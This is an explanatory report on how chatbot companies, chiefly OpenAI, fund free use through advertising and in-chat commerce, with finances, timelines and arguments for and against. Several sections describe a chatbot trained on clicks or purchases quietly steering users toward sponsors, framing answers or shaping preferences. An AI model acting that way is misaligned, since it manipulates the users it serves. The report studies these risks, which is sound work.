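# Advertising, shopping and adult content in AI chatbots, and the incentives they create

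## How chatbot companies earn money and why they are adding new sources

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, has about 1.2 billion weekly users. Its rivals for the general public include Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI, Grok from Elon Musk's xAI, Perplexity, and Anthropic's Claude. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue a passage usefully. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. OpenAI has earned most of its money so far from subscriptions and sales to businesses. Since 2025, it and several of its rivals have also sought income from advertisements in the chat, purchases made within the conversation and, at a few companies, romantic or sexual talk for adults.

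### What a free user costs

Chatbot companies typically offer a limited free tier and paid tiers that raise the limits or add features. For ChatGPT in the United States, Goldman (2026), in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, lists a Go plan at $8 a month, Plus at $20 and Pro at $200, as well as plans for businesses. Go is cheaper in some countries, such as India, where it costs 399 rupees (roughly $4.40), according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI.

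Companies also sell access to their models to firms that build their own products on them, and charge by the amount of text processed. A firm that deploys a model is called its operator. The operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and the user normally does not see. A shop might use the system prompt to set the tone of its customer-service assistant or tell it which products to mention first. OpenAI is both the developer and the operator of the model behind ChatGPT.

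Every chatbot answer costs money to produce. The model generates text one word fragment at a time, and specialised chips must run a new round of calculations for each fragment. Long answers therefore cost more than short ones, and answers that the model reasons through first cost even more. Every message from a free user adds to the company's bill, whereas an extra visitor to most web software adds almost nothing.

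*ChatGPT Shows Ads* cites an estimate that OpenAI's computing cost more than $9 billion in 2025. That is a little over $11 for each of the 800 million weekly users that the chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that October. A typical free user cost less, because the same computing also trained new models and served paying customers. Until 2026, paying customers and investors covered the cost of free users.

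The share of ChatGPT users who pay is growing but remains small. OpenAI told reporters on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, about one in twelve of its weekly users. The company had reported 50 million in February, but Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, warns against reading this as a doubling because the earlier number left out business plans. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item, reports that OpenAI also had more than 9 million paying business users in February. Adding them gives about 59 million out of 900 million weekly users, or about one in fifteen.

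### Revenue, losses and run rates

OpenAI spends far more than it takes in. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, including stock-based pay, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). The company forecasts revenue of about $35 billion for all of 2026 and expects that to triple in 2027.

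The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) cites people familiar with OpenAI's finances, who put its cash burn, the amount by which money going out exceeds money coming in, at $45 billion for 2026 and another $40 billion for 2027. In *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, 杨 (2026) writes that the company burned $8 billion in 2025 and in February had expected to burn $25 billion in 2026. 杨 names computing contracts and hardware development as the main causes.

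*OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would cover about three years at the forecast rate. But OpenAI is struggling to close a $20 billion funding round and plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, so it has a strong reason to show investors new, fast-growing sources of income. Most of these figures come from leaks, because OpenAI is a private company and does not publish full accounts.

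Many revenue figures in this field are annualised run rates, which scale up revenue from a recent period, such as a month, to a full year. These can differ widely from the revenue actually earned over a year. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $20 billion, but that was the annualised rate near the end of the year. The actual total was much lower. 杨 reports that OpenAI expects nearly $13 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026 alone, which would almost match its revenue for all of 2025.

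OpenAI's company-wide run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Forlini, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that it had barely changed in two months and was about 20% below the company's internal target. It is not fully clear how OpenAI calculates the figure. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes it as a mix of current subscription income and a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini.

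The pressure to find new revenue varies by company. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, took in nearly $17 billion in the third quarter with an operating loss of $567 million, and 杨 reports that more cash came in than went out. Google can fund Gemini from an advertising business worth $265 billion a year. OpenAI has neither advantage, and it has moved further into advertising than it might have planned in January, when it still called subscriptions its long-term priority.

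### How the changes came about

The three changes overlapped, and OpenAI took part in all of them.

- **September 2025.** OpenAI introduces shopping inside ChatGPT. Logged-in users can buy from participating merchants, among them Etsy, without leaving the chat.
- **October 2025.** Altman announces that ChatGPT will allow erotic conversation for adults whose age the company has checked, starting in December. OpenAI misses that date.
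- **2 December 2025.** Altman issues an internal "code red" directive that halts work on advertising, as the trade news site PPC Land recounts.
- **16 January 2026.** The halt ends. In OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the company brings the $8 Go plan to the United States and says that it will test advertisements there.
- **9 February 2026.** The first advertisements appear, for logged-in American adults on the Free and Go plans.
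- **August 2026.** Advertising reaches continental Europe. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) names 31 countries and repeats that only Free and Go users will see advertisements.
- **2 December 2026.** OpenAI offers "dots", agents that carry out tasks for a user over days or weeks, to Plus subscribers worldwide. One example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is a dot that notices a price cut on a television the user has just bought and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

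Paying for a subscription usually removes advertisements, but Go subscribers still see them. The 100 million "paying subscribers" therefore include people who see advertisements, and OpenAI has not said how many of the 100 million are on Go.

Other companies have made different choices, and some have reversed them. Perplexity started selling advertisements before OpenAI did, then began to withdraw them. The table therefore dates each entry. An entry from 2025 or early 2026 records what a company did or announced then, and the company may have changed its position by December 2026.

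| Company | Advertising | Shopping and sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | On the Free and Go plans, in more than 80 countries (October 2026) | Buying in the chat introduced September 2025; dots that watch prices, on paid plans (December 2026). Erotic conversation announced October 2025, then delayed |
| Google (Gemini) | No plans for advertisements in the Gemini app, but advertisements in the AI summaries above search results (January 2026, from Goldman) | Payment inside Gemini announced January 2026 |
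| Microsoft (Copilot) | In the chat since 2023, when the product was called Bing Chat | In-chat checkout launched January 2026. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, ruled out erotica in October 2025 |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Conversations help to select advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in most countries (from December 2025) | Shopping agents promised, and a block on teenagers' use of AI characters announced (both January 2026) |
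| xAI (Grok) | Musk told advertisers that they would be able to pay for a place in Grok's suggestions (August 2025) | Flirtatious companion character released July 2025 |
| Perplexity | Began November 2024; executives said that they were phasing it out (February 2026) | Buying in the chat for paying American users since November 2024 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Promised to keep Claude free of advertisements (February 2026) | Interest in agents that buy for the user (February 2026). Usage policy bars sexually explicit material (September 2025) |

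### The growth of advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began with large advertisers. According to PPC Land, the first buyers had to commit at least $200,000 and paid $60 per thousand showings of an advertisement. The minimum therefore bought about 3.3 million showings. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*, citing Reuters, reports that six weeks later the advertising business had passed $100 million in annualised revenue and had more than 600 advertisers.

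OpenAI (2026) then widened the market, announcing on 7 May that it would extend the pilot to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. That month it also opened Ads Manager, a self-service tool that lets small firms buy advertisements without going through a sales team. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that the run rate had reached $1 billion by 31 August, with advertisements available in over 40 countries. By then, most campaigns used bidding in which the advertiser pays for clicks or aims for a result such as a sale, rather than buying showings alone.

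OpenAI listed 63 countries for ChatGPT ads in late September, by the count in Rijo's *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (2026). By 21 October it had added 26 more and had over 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August. The new total is probably 89 countries, the sum of 63 and 26, although The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) also gives 89, but dates it to August, when OpenAI's own count was half that.

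According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave the latest revenue figure at an industry event in early December. She said advertising had been running at $2 billion a year before the holiday period and reached $3 billion a year after Cyber Monday, the online sales day that fell on 30 November. The $3 billion figure comes from a spoken remark and reflects an unusually busy period. In a statement to Forlini that week, OpenAI said only that advertising was "scaling rapidly".

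Even the pre-holiday rate of $2 billion a year is double the rate in late August, about three months earlier. The number of advertisers grew roughly fivefold, so the average advertiser now spends less, about $20,000 a year at the pre-holiday rate compared with $50,000 in August. This is to be expected when small firms join through a self-service tool.

OpenAI's actual advertising revenue in 2026 must be far below $3 billion, because the run rate stayed under $1 billion until late August. A rough sum over the published rates suggests a total somewhat under $1 billion. In January, the company was expecting "low billions", according to a Financial Times report that Goldman cites. Revenue has grown very fast but may still have fallen short of that expectation. Even the post-holiday figure is only about 6% of the whole company's run rate of $50 billion.

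Advertising revenue of $3 billion a year comes to $2.50 for each of the 1.2 billion weekly users. A Go subscriber paying the American price of $8 a month brings in $96 a year, about 38 times as much.

The comparison is rough. The run rate followed a seasonal peak, and using the pre-holiday rate gives $1.67. But many of the 1.2 billion people never see an advertisement, because they are on Plus or a higher plan or live in countries where OpenAI does not sell advertising. Income per person who does see advertisements is therefore higher than the simple division suggests, and very probably higher still in rich countries. The subscription figure also needs adjusting, since a Go subscriber in India pays about $53 a year and Go subscribers bring in advertising income as well as their fee.

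None of these corrections is nearly large enough to close a 38-fold gap. A subscriber is worth much more to OpenAI than a free user who sees advertisements, so the company would gain by converting free users into subscribers wherever it could. It would need about 31 million new Go subscribers at the American price to match $3 billion a year. In the meantime, advertising lets it earn something from the roughly 1.1 billion people who have not subscribed, and that income rises with the number of conversations where it can show an advertisement.

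## The case for paying for chatbots with advertising and sales

Every answer to a free user costs OpenAI money. Supporters of advertising argue that someone has to cover that cost and that advertisers are willing to. They say users lose little as long as ads stay out of the answers, and may gain if the ads show them something they want. OpenAI makes this case, and so do some outside analysts.

### Access for people who will not pay

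OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, made this argument at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. She said the company's mission was to build artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that matches human abilities, for humanity and "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026).

Ben Thompson, an analyst whose newsletter Stratechery is funded by subscriptions, makes this argument more strongly. In *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison*, he observes that advertising gives rich and poor people the same search engine and the same Instagram, while AI companies give free users a much worse product than paying ones. He cannot see how a company that thinks AI improves the world could turn down advertising money that would narrow that gap.

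Thompson had made the commercial argument for advertising to Sam Altman in March 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. A company that raises its subscription price loses some customers. If it earns more from advertisers instead, users still pay nothing. Thompson doubted that most people would ever pay for productivity software, even when it was clearly worth the money. "Let's find out," Altman answered. The share of users who pay has grown since then, but it is still closer to what Thompson expected.

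Other companies have also turned to advertising. Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, recalls in *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* that Reed Hastings of Netflix called advertising "exploitation" in 2020, and that Netflix earned more than $1.5 billion from it in 2025. Simon thinks many chatbot users will probably never pay.

The comparison with older services is weaker on costs. Simon notes that platforms can usually earn money from an extra user at almost no extra cost, which is not true of chatbots. Even at the rate reached after Cyber Monday, advertising brings in less than a quarter of what OpenAI spent on computing per weekly user in 2025, though not all of that computing served free users. Advertising therefore helps pay for free use, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the cost it covers.

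Critics also doubt the motive. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) links the decision to internal documents that projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. But a company can need the money and still use it to widen access, so the better test is what free users receive. People on the Free plan can turn advertisements off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* (autumn 2026). Free users who accept advertisements therefore gain those extra messages and tools. However, OpenAI sets the limits on both versions, and it could make the one with advertisements look generous by cutting the other.

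Go subscribers do not have that choice and must move up to Plus or drop back to Free to avoid advertisements. The access argument applies to them only if advertising keeps the price of Go down.

### When an advertisement helps the person who sees it

Altman credits Instagram with changing his view of advertising. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, from October 2025, he said its advertisements had led him to buy things he would never otherwise have found. He had regarded other internet advertising as "sort of like a tax". Thompson has had the same experience, and adds that a small firm can now sell to the whole world but needs some way to tell people it exists.

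Chatbots seem well suited to advertising because people tell them what they want, what they can spend and what they have ruled out. In an example from Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, someone who asks for help choosing a mattress may then see a mattress advertisement. According to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, the company has also begun testing Sponsored Agents, which let users who click on an advertisement ask questions of a chatbot sponsored by the business.

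Altman himself raised a good objection. He told the economist Tyler Cowen in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025) that ads on Google search depend on Google doing badly. If the best result were already at the top, nobody would need to buy the space above it. By the same reasoning, if ChatGPT has already named the best mattress for a buyer, an ad for another one can only distract.

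One argument for advertisements in chatbots is that an answer covers only what the user asked about and what the model knows. It may leave out a new company with few reviews, which an advertisement could introduce. An advertisement may also offer something the user had not thought to request. In OpenAI's launch illustration, a person planning a shared meal sees an advertisement for an enchilada kit beneath the planning tips. The benefit to users is most plausible in cases like this, where the advertisement adds to the answer rather than competing with it.

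Thompson, despite his enthusiasm, called OpenAI's first advertisements "terrible". Matching them to the conversation limits advertising sales to chats that suit an advertiser, and makes users suspect a link between the advertisement and the answer. He would prefer OpenAI to learn each person's general interests, as Meta does, and advertise things unrelated to the question, though this would require more personal data. OpenAI now does some of both, since its system can also draw on past chats and memory when a user has personalisation switched on.

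In August 2026, OpenAI reported that one online retailer had earned three times what it spent on advertisements over 28 days, and that new customers made up more than 80% of the advertising traffic measured by one technology partner. The second figure supports the claim about discovery, but neither shows that buyers got better products than they would have chosen from the answer alone. In March, OpenAI said that users rarely dismissed advertisements, which is consistent with people either liking or ignoring them.

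### How Altman changed his position

Altman never ruled advertising out. When Google's chatbot was still called Bard, he said he "wouldn't say never" and that advertising might suit people who had no other way to get access, according to B&T's *AI Has Put World In Danger, But We Might Take Ads*. But in March 2024 he said, "I kind of hate ads just as an aesthetic choice," according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. He liked that people paid for ChatGPT and knew that advertisers had no influence on its answers. He feared a future in which a person asks a question and the chatbot recommends a product or a holiday destination. He also thought OpenAI could pay for its computing without advertising.

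Two months later, at Harvard, he called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and advertising "a last resort", as quoted in The Irish Times' *What do ads on ChatGPT tell us about the AI race?* (2026). His reason was that advertisements "somewhat fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with those of the company. The plan at the time was for rich people's payments to support free access for everyone else, according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026).

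Altman's tone softened during 2025. In March, Thompson asked him whether serving billions of people meant advertising, and he said, "I hope not. I'm not opposed." He was more excited about charging a lot for an automated software engineer than about making "some number of dimes" from advertisements. On OpenAI's podcast, he said he was "not totally against it", The Keyword reported. By October he expected the company to try advertising at some point, though he did not think it would be the largest source of income. OpenAI announced its advertising test three months later, and Altman cited the cost of infrastructure and the many users who prefer not to pay, according to Storyboard18.

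Altman stopped believing that OpenAI could manage without advertising revenue, but his condition for an acceptable advertisement hardly changed. In 2024 and again in 2025 he objected to payments that alter the answer, and OpenAI's principles forbid such payments. The principles do less to meet the objection he raised at Harvard, because a company that sells advertising has a second set of customers to please, wherever the advertisement appears on the screen.

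### OpenAI's principles and exclusions

OpenAI published five principles with its January announcement. The help page shortens them but links to the original, so OpenAI has not withdrawn the parts it left out.

| Principle | Promise in January 2026 | Wording in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission alignment | Advertising always supports OpenAI's mission and wider access to AI | Same promise, shorter |
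| Answer independence | Advertisements do not influence answers, which OpenAI optimises for what is most helpful to the user. They are always separate and clearly labelled | Drops the sentence about helpfulness. Elsewhere the page adds that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" answers |
| Conversation privacy | OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells user data to them | Same promise. An advertiser sees only messages that a user sends to it directly |
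| Choice and control | Users can turn off personalisation and clear their advertising data. There will always be a way to avoid advertisements, including an ad-free paid tier | Adds the free option with lower limits |
| Long-term value | OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts trust and user experience before revenue | Same promise |

Users can also hide or report an advertisement and ask why they are seeing it. If they turn personalisation off, they still see advertisements, but OpenAI selects them using only the current chat and basic information such as general location and language. Temporary Chats, which do not use or update ChatGPT's memory, have no advertisements.

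Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and education accounts have stayed ad-free, but OpenAI has promised only that at least one paid tier will have no ads. DeepLearning.AI pointed out in *ChatGPT Shows Ads* that this leaves room to extend advertising to other paid plans.

OpenAI also excludes accounts whose holders say they are under 18, or whose behaviour suggests it. In January the test covered only logged-in adults. The help page now mentions advertisements for logged-out users and says these are suitable for all audiences. If a visitor has no account, OpenAI has no account history from which to estimate their age, so a child can presumably see these advertisements.

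OpenAI's rule against advertising near sensitive topics has changed most. In January, the company kept advertisements away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". The help page now lists "personal health" and leaves out the word "regulated". This reflects a change made in April, when OpenAI stopped blocking advertisements by default in conversations where users seek medical, legal or financial advice, according to the change log in its *Ad policies* (2026). An advertisement could now appear with a general question about cholesterol, but should not appear with a message about the user's own heart disease. The November version also bars advertisements from conversations that reveal grief, loneliness, serious money trouble or an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Meanwhile, approved American advertisers can promote health insurance, hospitals, credit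 cards and personal loans.

John Battelle, who has written about the search business for decades, expected this sort of drift. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) compares OpenAI's modest first format with Google's 25 years earlier and notes that OpenAI reserved the right to add "additional formats, objectives and buying models". OpenAI has since made several additions, including picture advertisements that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. In February, OpenAI said it would show the most relevant advertisement first, but it now also weighs advertisers' bids.

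These changes expand where and for whom OpenAI advertises, but none of them breaks its promise about answers, which are still not for sale. The picture advertisements are labelled and disappear when the image is ready, and a Sponsored Agent opens only after a click. But the looser health rule shows that OpenAI is willing to revise a published limit within three months of launch.

### Commissions on sales

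Altman was more open to commissions. In March 2025 he suggested charging a fee of about 2% when someone buys a product found through ChatGPT, without ever letting payments change what the chatbot recommends. He told Cowen that ranking a worse hotel above a better one for money would probably be "catastrophic" for users' relationship with ChatGPT, but that taking the same cut of every hotel booking would probably be fine.

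A uniform commission rate removes the reason to favour one seller over another at the same price, but still leaves a reason to favour expensive things. At 2%, OpenAI earns $6 on a $300 room and $3 on a $150 room. A flat fee per booking would remove that incentive.

Cowen was not worried about paid rankings. He doubted that commissions would bring in much money, because a user could find a hotel with an expensive model and then book it through a cheap rival agent. OpenAI could then charge no more than the cheapest agent, which would leave little money for better models. Altman largely agreed. He expected margins to fall across the economy and said hotel booking was certainly not the way to make money from the world's smartest model.

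### Whether competition keeps the company honest

Altman responds to doubts about OpenAI's promises by arguing that breaking them would hurt the company. He told Stratechery that trust in ChatGPT "would fall precipitously" if its answers were anything other than the best it could give. Users who object can switch to a competitor such as Claude. Simon adds that many countries already prohibit hidden advertising, so a company that users caught doing it would face lawsuits as well as lose users.

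This deterrent works only if users can tell when an answer has been steered. A user who sees only one answer can't compare it with another, and a slight preference for a sponsor looks much like an honest opinion. Leaving may also become harder. In the same interview, Altman described an assistant that people would use everywhere and want to "still know" them. A rival would have to start with no information about the user. The strength of the deterrent depends on how much the company earns from a steered sale and how many users it expects to lose over it.

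OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" in March 2026 and said in August that its measures of trust had "remained strong", but it gave no figures with either statement. Trust could also stay stable if the answers had changed without anyone noticing.

### What to expect if this view is right

If the supporters are right, advertisements should stay outside the answer even as advertising grows and OpenAI tries the "more native" formats it has promised. The same model should give equivalent answers to Free users who see advertisements, Free users who have turned them off and Plus subscribers. A company should not appear more often or more favourably in ChatGPT's recommendations once it begins to advertise.

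Advertising and sales should not make answers worse either. Any decline would probably appear first in answers about what to buy, where advertisers have the most money at stake, so researchers could compare those with answers to questions that don't interest advertisers.

Free access should widen too. Message limits and the quality of the free model are better measures of this than the number of users, because ChatGPT was already growing before advertising began. As advertising income grows, the limits should rise and the free model should get better, without OpenAI tightening the limits for free users who have turned advertisements off.

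## The case that advertising will bend a chatbot against its users

The more careful critics accept that OpenAI will probably keep its promises at first, but worry about what it will do once it depends on the money. In their view, advertising income becomes a target inside the company, and managers who must meet it change the advertising formats, then the measures of success, and eventually the way they train the model. These changes leave users worse off in ways they cannot easily see, because a chatbot gives one fluent answer instead of a list of results like a search engine. Any step in this argument could be wrong, and some are much better supported than others.

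### Brin and Page on search engines

Sergey Brin and Larry Page were doctoral students at Stanford when they described their prototype of Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998). In an appendix, they wrote that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

One of the top results for "cellular phone" in Brin and Page's prototype search engine was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They wrote that a company selling advertising to phone makers would have trouble justifying that result to its customers. They also noticed that a major search engine did not return a large airline's home page when people searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement tied to that search, which a better engine would have made unnecessary.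 Altman made the same point about Google 27 years later. Brin and Page did not show that anyone had hidden the page on purpose, but the search company stood to lose money by fixing the fault.

Brin and Page thought users would punish a search engine for open bias but miss subtle bias. OpenText, which reportedly sold the top places in its search results, caused an uproar and did not survive as a search business. But a search engine could slightly raise the scores of friendly companies and lower those of their competitors. Brin and Page thought this would be very hard to detect and could still shift a market.

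Google took up advertising anyway. In *For What It's Worth*, Battelle (2007) reread the appendix and remarked on the "increasing creep" in the number of ads among Google's results. His remark supports the prediction that ads take up more and more of the page, but it is much weaker evidence that Google tilted its unpaid results towards advertisers, the bias Brin and Page feared most.

### Two warnings from February 2026

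Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on 9 February 2026, the day the first advertisements appeared in ChatGPT. She had spent two years there working on safety policy and on how the company built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She wrote in a New York Times essay that she did not object to advertising itself, since models are expensive to run. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's principles but feared that later ones would not. She wrote that the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*.

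Hitzig cited Facebook, which promised strong protection for users' data and then weakened its promises under pressure from its advertising business. She thought ChatGPT's users had more to lose. They had told it about medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, partly because they believed it had "no ulterior agenda". Facebook is only one example, but it shows that a company can make a promise sincerely and later abandon it.

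In the same month, Anthropic promised in *Claude is a space to think* that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations and no paid product placements in Claude's answers. It gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would explore possible causes such as stress, habits and surroundings, but if it carried advertising, the company would also have an interest in turning the conversation into a sale.

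Anthropic objects even to labelled ads outside the chatbot's answers. It says these ads still give a company a reason to keep people chatting longer and bring them back more often, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. It accepts that ads users choose to see might avoid some of these problems, but believes that advertising incentives "tend to expand over time" as companies build them into revenue targets and product plans.

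Anthropic's argument may be right, but the company gains commercially from making it. It promoted its ad-free promise in a Super Bowl campaign that mocked advertising in chatbots. It also gives up much less than OpenAI would by refusing advertisements, because its income comes from business contracts and paid subscriptions and its free audience is far smaller. In reply to the campaign, Altman said that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the United States, and that Anthropic sold "an expensive product to rich people", as PPC Land reported.

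Anthropic's promise isn't permanent either, since the company says it will explain its reasons if it ever needs to revisit the decision. The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* predicted that Anthropic and other companies would probably have to follow OpenAI unless they found another way to pay for their computing. Anthropic seems to have done so, at least for now, by selling to businesses.

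### Advertising income as a target

OpenAI has told investors to expect $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios (2026), which cites a source familiar with the presentations. That is a fortyfold increase in four years. $100 billion would be $83 a year for each of today's 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with $2.50 at the rate of advertising revenue OpenAI reached after Cyber Monday. Even with twice as many users, OpenAI would need about $42 a year from each.

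OpenAI already sells advertising in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, so opening in more cannot close a gap of that size. The company will have to show each person more advertisements or make each advertisement more valuable to the advertiser.

Investors add to the pressure. OpenAI has to justify a valuation of $852 billion before it sells shares to the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026). It also appears to be well behind its ad revenue target for 2026. The research firm Emarketer had already cast doubt on the company's targets in July, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's ambitious ad revenue goals look like AI-generated money, analysis says* (2026). OpenAI has not said publicly whether it will lower its target or push harder to meet it.

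The best reply to this part of the argument comes from Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, who told Heath (2026) that advertising would remain a minority of revenue for "probably forever". Advertising now makes up about 6% of the company's run rate, and a manager who risked the other 94% to increase it would be making a bad trade. That is a good reason to doubt that advertisers have much influence over OpenAI today. In 2030, however, advertising could bring in $100 billion and still be a minority of revenue if the total were above $200 billion, and OpenAI would find that much income very hard to give up.

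### From targets to formats, measures and training

OpenAI's advertising formats have already changed. In January, the company planned to put advertisements at the bottom of answers. In September, it began testing Sponsored Agents. By October, it was also testing advertisements that appear while ChatGPT processes a request (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*).

OpenAI has also changed how it measures success as it has moved from selling showings to selling clicks and purchases. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced more tools for tracing purchases back to advertisements. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists ten partner companies for this work and gives early results. For example, WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each new customer that its tracking firm credited to ChatGPT advertisements than it typically paid through search advertising.

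These figures measure what advertisers gain. OpenAI has published nothing as precise about users' trust or whether buyers were happy with what they bought. Managers tend to improve what they can measure, so this imbalance gives the critics some support.

The step from measurement to training is more speculative, but the mechanism is simple. Developers train chatbots partly by scoring sample answers and adjusting the model to produce more like those that scored well. If clicks or purchases counted towards the score, even slightly, the model would learn to give answers that lead to them, without anyone telling it to sell. Rewarding return visits could have a similar but less direct effect. Hitzig says that OpenAI already optimises for engagement, though the company denies in its principles that it optimises for time spent.

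But a company can keep its advertising system separate from the model that writes the answers, much as a newspaper can separate its reporters from its advertising staff. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses a custom language model to interpret conversations and run the auctions for advertising space. Its engineers can therefore make the advertising more profitable without changing the model that writes the answers. Simo told Heath that ChatGPT's advertising would look more like Google's, which responds to what a person is trying to do, than like the Facebook system she helped build. A search company can earn money from someone who buys a kettle and leaves, so it has less reason to prolong the visit.

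The objection describes the present well. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, found that every major system whose advertising they could document in May 2026 visibly separated advertisements from answers. They knew of no publicly documented product that auctioned places inside the generated text, although researchers had already designed several such auctions. The critics' case therefore depends on whether OpenAI would keep the separation if removing it became very profitable.

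### What users would lose

Many problems have solutions that nobody sells. Someone who sleeps badly may only need to drink less coffee or go to bed at a regular time, and no advertiser pays for that advice. A model that favoured products could recommend a good pillow and still fail the user by giving less emphasis to the free remedy. The phone study returned by Brin and Page's prototype was similarly useful and just as hard to sell advertising against.

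Users could also pay more than they need to, or lose time in a conversation that the company had a reason to prolong. Even if the answers stayed honest, people might start to doubt them, which Anthropic counts as a harm in itself.

Commercial influence can also help people. Qiu and Mei point out that users have limited attention and may benefit when a system shows them a relevant product or summarises good evidence about it. Anthropic itself accepts that helping and selling "may often align". A person who cannot afford a subscription might reasonably prefer a slightly biased assistant to none.

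How much a user loses depends on how much worse the chatbot's suggestion is than the best one available. The difference may be trivial among mattresses of similar price and quality, but it could be serious for a loan or a medical treatment. OpenAI's looser rules on health and financial topics therefore matter more than its new picture formats.

### One answer in place of a list

A search page lists many results, so users who distrust the first can look at others, and they have learned to expect that some are paid. A chatbot usually compares the options and drops most of them before the user sees anything.

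Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities: the chance that the system recommends a product when someone has intervened for commercial reasons, and the chance that it would do so otherwise. In their notation, for a product *x*, a user's preferences *u*, a context *c* and an intervention *π*:

P(*x* | do(*π*), *u*, *c*) − P(*x* | do(∅), *u*, *c*)

Suppose a chatbot recommends a certain mattress in 20 of 100 similar conversations, and in 30 of 100 once the maker starts paying. The payment has raised the rate by ten percentage points, but a user who sees only one conversation cannot tell whether the payment caused the recommendation.

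The influence need not involve a named product at all. Qiu and Mei distinguish four levels, which can be applied to the person who sleeps badly:

- **Product mention:** the chatbot names a brand of sleep supplement.
- **Framing:** it dwells on supplements in general and barely mentions caffeine.
- **Redirection:** it steers the person towards booking a paid consultation.
- **Preference shaping:** over many months, the person comes to look for something to buy whenever they sleep badly.

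Software can already detect advertising text inserted into an answer, with high accuracy in at least one study. Qiu and Mei see no comparable way to detect the deeper levels, where the answer may contain no suspicious sentence.

Anthropic's contrast between lists and answers is easy to overstate, though. Brin and Page feared quiet bias in a list, and a user who sees ten results cannot tell that an eleventh deserved to be among them. Chatbot users can also ask a rival chatbot the same question in a few seconds. Hidden steering is hard for a single user to notice, but researchers might still find it by running hundreds of conversations with and without advertising and comparing them.

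### When steering pays

A simple inequality shows when the fear of losing users, on which Altman relies, is enough to keep answers honest. Let *g* be the extra money a company earns each year per user by steering answers, *L* the share of users who leave because of it, and *V* what a user is worth to the company each year. Steering pays when

*g* > *L* × *V*

A hypothetical company has 600 users, each worth $60 a year, and could earn an extra $10 from each by steering them, for a total gain of $6,000. Each user who leaves costs it $60, so 100 departures would cancel the gain, and steering pays if fewer than one in six users leave. This assumes the company still gains the full $6,000 when users leave. If it also loses the extra $10 from each user who leaves, the limit is one in seven.

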